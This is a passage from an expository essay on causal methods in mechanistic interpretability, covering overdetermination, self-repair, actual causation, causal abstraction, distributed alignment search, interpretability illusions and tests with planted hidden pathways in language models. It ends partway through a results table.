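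Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers systematically miss such causes. Redundancy seems to be common, since a layer contains thousands of neurons that act at once and engineers can delete many parts of a trained network with little loss of performance. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, experiments that change one component at a time will be worst at finding the most redundant kinds. Researchers could test combinations of components instead, but even GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

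Redundancy also makes the results of automated searches unstable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran one such search on the same copying task. The method deletes connections that seem not to matter. It kept different connections on different runs, though the resulting subnetworks did the task equally well. They attribute this partly to redundancy, since a connection can look dispensable while another route remains.

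Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, as in the last column of the table, so corrupting either head has a visible effect. But researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and many small contributions can each fall below it.

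All of this is consistent with Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which allows other interventions to hold B fixed. Changing A changes the answer when B is held at its corrupted value, so A counts as a cause. Noising A on the clean prompt tests A's effect only when B has its clean value.

### Chains of causes

Mueller's second argument is that dependence between neighbouring links in a causal chain does not guarantee dependence between its ends. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to conclude that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, because the hiker would have been fine without it.

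Head A might strengthen both head B, which favours "Mary", and head C, which opposes "Mary" equally. Patching A would change both later heads but not the logit difference. A researcher who keeps only the components that affect the output would discard A and miss part of how B gets its signal.

Mueller gives a real example from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. An earlier study had traced how the model predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3, and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number. Nothing in the resulting diagram fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis but measured the effect on the feature itself instead of the final prediction. This revealed the missing steps. The first layer detects individual numbers, the next detects lists of numbers, and the one after that detects increasing sequences. Including such local effects makes the diagram much larger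 and adds features that may have little to do with the behaviour, such as one for numbers in citations.

Partial cancellation is common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. This is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, it averaged about −0.2, so each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. GPT-2 does not show this pattern. In the models that do show it, a layer's immediate effect on the residual stream is a poor guide to how much of that effect lasts.

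### Self-repair

In the examples of redundancy above, both heads were active from the start. In GPT-2 small, however, Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the heads that copy the right name, other heads began copying it. This is closer to what philosophers call pre-emption, in which a backup would produce the effect if the actual cause didn't produce it first.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word, with all other activations fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller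 than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should disrupt later layers too.

Later layers were compensating for the ablated ones. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 caused those of layer 20 to contribute more. Feed-forward layers near the end, which usually reduce the logit of the most likely word, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate from dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but the Chinchilla model had been trained without it.

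Backup components can hide almost all of the effect of ablating a component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, which reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, or 11%. When they also ablated the eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each group alone. Mueller suggests that simple ablation will at least reveal the primary component in such cases, but it does so only because the backups compensate incompletely, and here the remaining effect is small.

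Gong and colleagues also proved that some backups are undetectable in the intact network, because a completely inactive backup can have the same activation, derivative and zero effect when ablated as a head that does nothing. Their method requires the user to specify the primary heads first. It then ablates each head twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and looks for heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the primary heads are gone. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

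Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. Suppose that a head adds 5 to the logit difference and a later neuron subtracts two fifths of whatever the head adds, so that together they contribute 3. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 3 instead of 5. This looks like repair, but the neuron has only stopped offsetting the head's contribution. The two explanations predict different responses when the head's output is weakened gradually. A backup that switches on should stay flat until that output falls below some level and then rise, while a neuron that always subtracts a fixed fraction should respond in proportion throughout.

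They varied the strength of the signal in four models that were judging statements true or false, and 68 of the 81 later units they tested responded roughly linearly. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task also responded roughly linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. They checked the linear fits at signal strengths between those they had already fitted, so other smooth curves might have fit as well.

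A single explanation may not cover every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. The contribution of backup heads grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. The experimenters then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, as expected if they act as counterweights, but the backup heads' contribution did not grow. Ahmad and colleagues could reply that the signal reaches the backup heads through other layers. Even so, the two groups of heads respond to different things.

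### Actual causes

A researcher may know exactly what would happen under every intervention and still not know which attention head caused the model's answer on a particular sentence. Philosophers call this a question of actual causation. The usual starting point is the but-for test from law, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A.

This test fails in cases of pre-emption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw is plainly the cause, but without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) answer that an effect may depend on its cause only under certain contingencies, such as Billy not throwing. It is difficult to say which contingencies count, because Billy's throw would also make a difference if Suzy had not thrown.

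The version in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows a researcher to freeze other variables, but only at the values they actually had. A set of variables X having certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X had those values and the outcome occurred.
2. For some set W of other variables (possibly empty), changing X while freezing W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
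3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we instead remove Billy's throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle whatever else we hold fixed at its actual value, so his throw is not a cause.

A researcher can apply the same test to a network by corrupting the primary heads while holding the backups at their activations from the clean run. McGrath and colleagues suggested that actual causation might help assign responsibility in cases of self-repair. In an experiment that amounts to this test, Gong and colleagues ablated the three primary heads and held the backups their method had found fixed at their original outputs. The logit difference fell sharply. On Halpern's definition, the primary heads are therefore an actual cause of the logit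 difference being above the level it fell to in that experiment, even though ablating them alone barely lowers the logit difference.

The result is different when redundant causes act simultaneously. If lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, removing the match while the lightning remains changes nothing. Under Halpern's definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of a cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, each is a cause by itself, because those definitions permit a contingency in which the lightning did not strike. For two redundant heads, Halpern's definition is a reason to patch both together, and its third condition excludes any irrelevant third head that a researcher happened to patch at the same time.

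These definitions have many rivals. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original account and compares twelve formal definitions. Like Woodward's definition of a direct cause, the definitions identify causes only relative to a chosen set of variables. If a model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy have the same role in it, and the definition can distinguish them only when the model also includes whose rock hit. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model represents the situation better. A researcher who patches whole attention layers in GPT-2 small has one variable per layer, while a researcher who patches individual heads has twelve. If two redundant heads are in the same layer, only the second researcher can discover that either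 would have been enough.

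## Causal abstraction and the choice of variables

Woodward's four conditions do not specify which variables to use. Woodward requires only that a variable have at least two possible values, so a researcher studying GPT-2 small could test a single neuron, an attention head, the sum of two heads, or "anything that makes the model answer 'Mary'".

### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that because of this openness, interventionists cannot say why moderately general explanations are often the best ones. Her main example is a pigeon whose trainer has taught it to peck at anything red and at no other colour. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Consider three explanations, each with the alternative on which the pigeon would not have pecked:

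1. The target was scarlet (instead of cyan).
2. The target was red (instead of some other colour).
3. The target was red, or the pigeon got food, or someone tickled its chin, or someone electrically stimulated its cerebellum (instead of none of these).

All three cite a cause in Woodward's sense, but Woodward, like most people, prefers the second. His reason is proportionality, the requirement that a cause be just specific enough for its effect, so that each value of the cause goes with a different value of the effect. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails because it wrongly implies that the pigeon would ignore crimson. Franklin-Hall points out that "scarlet or cyan" also meets the requirement, since it has two values and each goes with a different outcome.

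To exclude the scarlet explanation, an interventionist could add exhaustivity, which requires the variable to cover every way in which the effect could have come about or failed to. This requirement favours red over scarlet, but it favours the third explanation over both. By the same standard, an ecologist explaining a fall in the number of rabbits should cite a single variable that covers foxes, floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes, rather than just a rise in the number of foxes.

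A third requirement, stability, instead favors the second explanation over the third. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red makes the pigeon peck only if there is light and the nerve from its eye is intact. Food and tickling have their own conditions, so the relation in the third explanation depends on more conditions than the one in the second. But we can build the conditions into the variable, as in "red with the light on and the nerve intact, or food with …". This variable meets all three requirements perfectly, yet an explanation that cites it conveys little more than that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks.

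An interventionist might reply that we should list colour, food and tickling as separate causes instead of combining them. Franklin-Hall answers that the interventionist would then have to prefer the most detailed list, with scarlet in place of red. Woodward's reply about irrelevant detail explains why we should cite red rather than scarlet, but we can list the causes separately only if we already count colour as one cause and food as another.

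Franklin-Hall sees two ways to justify a choice of variables. One is metaphysical and limits explanations to "natural" properties. Woodward has wanted to avoid this approach, and Franklin-Hall is wary of it because philosophers would probably just count as natural whatever properties scientists already use. The other is pragmatic and appeals to human interests. For example, John Campbell prefers variables that we can actually manipulate.

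### From activations to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when one causal model is a correct simplification of another. It provides a test for a whole set of variables at once, though it does not generate good ones. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it as a foundation for interpretability. Here the detailed model is the network, with one variable for each activation. The simple model is an algorithm that a person can understand, such as "add a and b, then add c".

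To connect them, the researcher specifies an alignment, which has two parts:

- **A grouping of activations.** Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of activations. No activation belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none.
- **A map for each group.** The map translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. For example, it might translate a certain pattern over four neurons into "a + b = 9".

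The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and translating can be done in either order with the same result. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ the map that translates the network's whole state. Then

τ(the network run under i) = the algorithm run under ω(i)

must hold for every intervention on the groups. Agreement of this kind does not by itself show where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes. The grouping supplies the location.

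Geiger and colleagues connect causal abstraction to proportionality. A map can merge several values into one, as "red" merges scarlet and crimson, only if swapping one merged value for another makes no difference to the rest of the algorithm. For a pigeon trained to peck at red things, a variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" would fail this test, because "not scarlet" merges crimson, which makes the pigeon peck, with colors such as blue, which do not.

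### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually test an alignment with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to both the network and the algorithm. During a run on a base input, they set one variable to the value it takes on a source input. The algorithm's output then gives an exact prediction of what the patched network should output, which ordinary activation patching lacks.

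Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that it computes a + b first and then adds c. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with output 15. In the source run, a + b is 4 + 5 = 9, so putting that value into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher runs the network on the base input, replaces the activations of the neurons she thinks hold a + b with their activations from the source run, and checks whether the network outputs 12.

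As the table shows, one swap is not enough to identify what the neurons hold. If they hold b + c, the network computes 1 + 11, which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the two hypotheses.

| What the swapped neurons hold | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
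| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy.

A network can give the right answer to every input and still fail this test. For example, a network might have three neurons that receive two positive numbers, x and y. The first computes x − y, the second y − x, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The third computes x + y. The network outputs half their total, which is always the larger number. For (7, 4), it outputs (3 + 0 + 11) / 2 = 7. We might summarise this as the algorithm "check which number is larger, then output that one", with the first two neurons holding the result of the check. If we keep the input (7, 4) but give those two neurons their values from (2, 5), where the second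 number is larger, the algorithm should output 4, but the network still outputs (0 + 3 + 11) / 2 = 7. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the network, although Geiger and colleagues present it as one when they use the network to illustrate how variables merge.

A perfect score can also be uninformative. Suppose an algorithm's only intermediate variable is "the answer", and a researcher aligns it with the network's entire last layer. Swapping that layer always produces the source input's answer, so any network that solves the task scores 100%. This variable is like the pigeon variable that covers every situation in which the pigeon pecks. Both are correct under the theory, so a researcher has to reject them on other grounds.

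### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons. Suppose s = a + b, two neurons hold n₁ = 2s − c and n₂ = s + 2c, and the next layer computes the total as (n₁ + 3n₂) / 5. The neurons hold 3 and 9 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 12 and 21 on the source input (4, 5, 6). Swapping only the first neuron gives 7.8 and swapping only the second gives 13.2, neither of which matches the predicted 12.

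The network still encodes the sum, but along a direction in activation space. The combination 2n₁ + n₂ always equals 5s, and 2n₂ − n₁ always equals 5c. If we set the first combination to its source value and keep the second at its base value, both neurons move to 15 and the network outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. It leaves the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation of one layer's activations as follows:

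1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
2. The method rotates the activations from the base and source runs into new coordinates.
3. It replaces the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source, rotates back and lets the network finish.
4. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error.
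5. After many such steps, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that played no part in training.

An early success involved hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that researchers could not align this algorithm with sets of neurons in a trained network, but found it after rotating the network's activation space.

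### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

A rotation is a simple kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires maps to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for it, under four further assumptions:

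- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the activations and assign it the value that the algorithm's variable would have. The third means that the map can then move the activations to a point that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore make the algorithm match the network almost regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

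The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. On hierarchical equality, they used a network with three layers of 16 units and compared rotations with flexible nonlinear maps, which were reversible neural networks. For the algorithm that compares both pairs, accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer stores the two comparisons separately there. But accuracy with the flexible maps was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

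They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The Mary and John sentence is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name. Only the two largest models they tested ever learn this task, but flexible maps scored 100% on the randomly initialised version of every model. The maps did less well on the fully trained versions of the small models, perhaps because those models' activations become too similar late in training for a map to separate.

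A model with random weights cannot answer correctly, so it does not get correct answers by tracking the order of names. The experiments therefore show that a high interchange intervention accuracy alone does not establish that a network implements an algorithm. Scores from rotations may still be informative. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, an eight-layer flexible map scored close to perfect throughout, while a rotation approached a perfect score only at the end, much as the model's own accuracy did. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may learn some of the task too.

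In another experiment, the flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. They had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order from the activations.

### Restricting the map

The natural response is to restrict the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard build this restriction into their definition, so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that even the most contrived map yields an implementation in a minimal sense, because anyone who has the map can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and a strict interventionist can hardly require more than that. But they deny that every such implementation explains much.

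They want an explanation to predict cases beyond those already studied. Suppose a child passes the equality task with shapes and faces. If she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also pass with arrows that point up or down. Someone who explains her success by a lookup table for the shapes and faces has no reason to expect this. The flexible maps that failed on new names would fail this test too.

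Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that Sutter and colleagues could not train reversible networks to find the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. That is true of only one of the algorithms, which stores the first object unchanged and stayed near 50% with every kind of map. For the others, flexible maps were easy enough to train, so the difficulty of training does little to prevent such maps from being found.

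Whether rotations are the right restriction depends on how networks store information. According to the linear representation hypothesis, they store it along directions, or in flat subspaces, of activation space. Many researchers who study language models assume this and have found variables that way, for tasks from arithmetic to sentiment. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can record a symbol's position in the length of a vector and its identity in the direction, so no linear map separates the two. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model.

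Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. Researchers who permit only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but if they permit any map, they can find whatever they look for, and there is no principled way to set a limit in between. The debate about how complex a probe may be reached a similar impasse. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the network stores variables linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity case by case.

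Restricting maps to rotations resembles Franklin-Hall's metaphysical option, since it amounts to a claim about which variables are natural for neural networks. Requiring prediction is closer to her pragmatic option and seems safer, because a researcher can check whether a map meets that requirement without first knowing how the network stores information. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

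### Tests where the right explanation is known

An accuracy score can be tested on systems whose correct explanation is undisputed. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten such systems, including a gas of simulated particles that the ideal gas law summarises, a transistor-level simulation of the 6502 processor, and a transformer compiled from a known sorting program. They paired each correct explanation with broken versions and tested more than thirty measures, including goodness of fit, probing and several forms of causal abstraction. Only the causal measures reliably separated good explanations from bad ones.

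They also planted six subtle faults in small models, and interchange intervention accuracy detected two. It compares only final outputs, so it can miss an algorithm whose intermediate variables behave wrongly. It also doesn't check the parts of the system that an explanation leaves out. In the network that adds three numbers, for example, the test would never disturb the neurons outside the groups, so it would not show whether they also affect the answer.

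Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error, which intervenes on several variables at once, compares the algorithm's variables that the researcher selects, and adds noise to the parts the explanation omits. It caught all six faults, but missed two of them without the noise, so checking what an explanation omits seems to be worth the extra runs. On most systems, 30 interventions were enough to expose a bad explanation, but rare errors require more. If an explanation is wrong on 1% of inputs, a researcher needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The new measure does not evaluate the map itself, so a contrived map can still pass.

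Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without naming the algorithm. For each network, they make variants by changing components that do not affect the behaviour. They then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of the network it came from more than those of the other network, where resemblance means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. A score of 1 means that the comparison does not distinguish the two networks, and a score near 0 means that it nearly always does.

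To calibrate the score, they hand-coded six transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. The sorting transformers scored 0.43 on average with one another and 0.01 with the other two. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 on average with each other and much higher within each family, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it relies on linear maps to compare activations and requires someone to have already found which components matter.

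### Confidence in an accuracy score

If a paper reports an interchange intervention accuracy of 93%, that figure is an average over the pairs the researchers sampled, and they may have watched the score as it came in and stopped sampling when it looked good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such scores as statistical estimates. In this approach, the researcher first states which inputs and interventions the average covers. If an algorithm has ten variables, swapping each with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5, so a score of 93% on one test is little evidence of how the model would score on the other.

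If the number of tests is fixed in advance, a standard bound gives how many are needed. To be within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For 95% confidence, 738 tests give a margin of 5 percentage points, while a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400.

This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher checks the results along the way and uses them to decide when to stop. Asiaee therefore also uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, and after 738 tests its margin is about 11 points instead of 5. A more refined version accounts for how much the results vary, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed between a tenth and a thirtieth as many tests. The researcher may also concentrate on the kinds of swap that seem to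 fail, provided she weights the results to correct for sampling them more often.

When Asiaee applied these methods to image classifiers and to GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names, some apparent differences between interpretability methods lacked statistical support. The intervals measure only sampling error, so with enough tests, the flexible maps for the untrained Pythia models would have a narrow interval just below 100%.

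## Interventions that succeed by a route the model does not use

Patching a single direction in activation space, without a flexible map, can produce the predicted output for the wrong reason, even in a network small enough to check by hand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input. It takes a number x, sets three hidden units to h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

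The input reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds the input, but its connection to the output has weight zero. The unit h₂ has a strong connection to the output but is 0 on every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the sum h₁ + h₂ carries the input. She takes 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, so the sum is 1 on the base run and 5 on the source run. As in distributed alignment search (DAS), she moves the activations along a single direction, here by raising h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts until their sum is 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the network outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as she predicted. The prediction also holds for every other pair of base and source inputs.

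No input makes h₂ equal 2. The patch switched on h₂, which normally does nothing, based on information from h₁, which cannot affect the output. Patching one direction within the pair changes the answer, but if she replaces both units completely with their source values, the hidden units become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

### What the patch shows

Asiaee notes that, in Pearl's terms, a patch replaces one or more of the network's equations, so the patched network is a slightly different system. The patch meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the sum, and the output changes, so the sum counts as a cause of the output. Requiring invariance doesn't exclude this result either, because the output follows the patched sum at every value.

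But the researcher wanted to know how the network copies numbers when nobody interferes with it. Deleting the connection from h₂ to the output would leave every ordinary answer unchanged, but the patch would stop working. So the network doesn't normally use the sum to copy its input, even though changing the sum would change the output. Similarly, Franklin-Hall's pigeon pecks when someone stimulates its cerebellum, but the electrode has no part in its response to a red target.

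### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to attend to the other name. The feed-forward sublayer of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seems to contribute very little, but DAS found a direction in it that appeared to carry the position.

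The table compares patches in that layer with patches in the residual stream just after it. A 100% reduction brings the logit difference to zero, and a larger reduction gives the wrong name the higher logit.

| Patch | Average reduction in logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
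| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first three rows resemble the small network. One direction has a large effect, but removing the part of it that cannot influence later layers eliminates most of that effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks easily, so DAS can also find directions that the model does use.

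Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common. The feed-forward layer they studied has 3,072 activations but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything later. Information from the stream still shows up in those dimensions, and DAS can combine a direction that carries it with a dormant direction. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

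Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this geometry will be common, but they object to calling it an illusion and consider the evidence from real models weak. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they interpret a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

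A second experiment was a search for directions that swap one fact for another, for example by making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to match the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and it would probably fail on any other pair.

They also apply the test in the table to h₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the input in the small network. After removing the disconnected part of its direction, they calculate that the patch yields 1.8 instead of 5. The result is lower because they leave the remaining direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length one restores the full 5, but rescaling does the same for the direction for h₁ + h₂. In this network, then, both directions fail the test without rescaling and pass it with rescaling.

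Their deeper point is that the small network has a second description. Let a = h₁ + h₂, b = h₁ − h₂ and c = h₃. The output is then a − b + c, which on any natural input is x − x + x. In these terms no variable is dormant, because a and b both carry the input and cancel each other. The patch changes a without changing b. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but doubt that GPT-2 works this way, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. The experiment with random weights seems to me the better argument, because a direction that exists whatever the weights are reveals little about what the model learned. The same is true of the flexible maps that fitted untrained networks.

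### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The worry that researchers might create activations no input could produce dates to at least *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018). In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues prove that for most arrangements of activations, patching individual coordinates will eventually create such activations.

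Suppose two neurons' natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this, because it is the only one in which every value of one neuron occurs with every value of the others. People's heights and weights don't fill such a box, since no tall adult weighs as little as a toddler.

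Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in Llama models. Adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS all moved activations away from their natural distribution. They call this divergence and distinguish two kinds:

- **Harmless divergence** makes no difference to the later computation that the researcher's claim is about. If W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing after that point.
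- **Pernicious divergence** activates a hidden pathway, meaning units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs, or prepares a change in behaviour that appears only in some other context.

They illustrate the pernicious kind with a network that assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three units is positive. Natural A inputs give totals of 0.25 and 0.5, each through one of the first two units, and B inputs give 0. The researcher adds the average difference between A and B to two B inputs, and their totals become 0.5 and 0.25, the same as those of natural A inputs. The 0.25 comes from the first unit, as it would naturally, but the 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input, and the researcher can't detect this from the outputs alone.

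In an extended version of the network, a context variable can push the decision to a third class, C. Normally the variable must exceed 1, but after the patch that activated the third unit, 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would conclude that the patched input behaves like a normal member of A.

Whether divergence is a problem depends on the claim. Makelov and colleagues make the same point about fact editing, in which engineers change a model's weights to replace one fact with another. Because the purpose is to alter the model, an edit can legitimately work through a dormant pathway. But a successful edit does not show that the edited layer had stored the original fact.

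As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from the average natural activation with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. But the penalty also reduces harmless divergence, and they had no general method for telling harmless divergence from harmful.

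### Planting hidden pathways

Such a method is hard to test on a real model, because nobody knows which patches succeeded by the normal route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their two main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

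A planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later feed-forward layer, u a chosen direction, and b slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts and can become active only when a patch pushes x further along u. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. After each patch they switched the units off, and if a successful patch then failed, it had succeeded by the wrong route.

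The pathways came in four versions. One added new units that affected the output directly, another drove a single existing neuron, and a third drove 64 neurons. The fourth spread the signal over 128 neurons and clipped it so that each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual. The experiments comprised 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

The obvious way to detect a wrong route is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen also propose a downstream test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which works as follows:

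1. Record the range of each later feed-forward neuron on natural prompts that produce the same answer as the patched run.
2. Repeat the patched run, forcing every neuron back into its range.
3. Divide the loss in logit difference by the typical size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

Suppose a patch produces a logit difference of 4, forcing the neurons into range lowers it to 1, and the typical size is 3. The score is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1. Divergence that has no effect on later layers scores 0.

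The next table shows how well each measure distinguished wrong-route successes from genuine ones. The figures are probabilities that the measure ranks a wrong-route success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers the four models and two tasks.

| Measure | First three versions | Every neuron in range |
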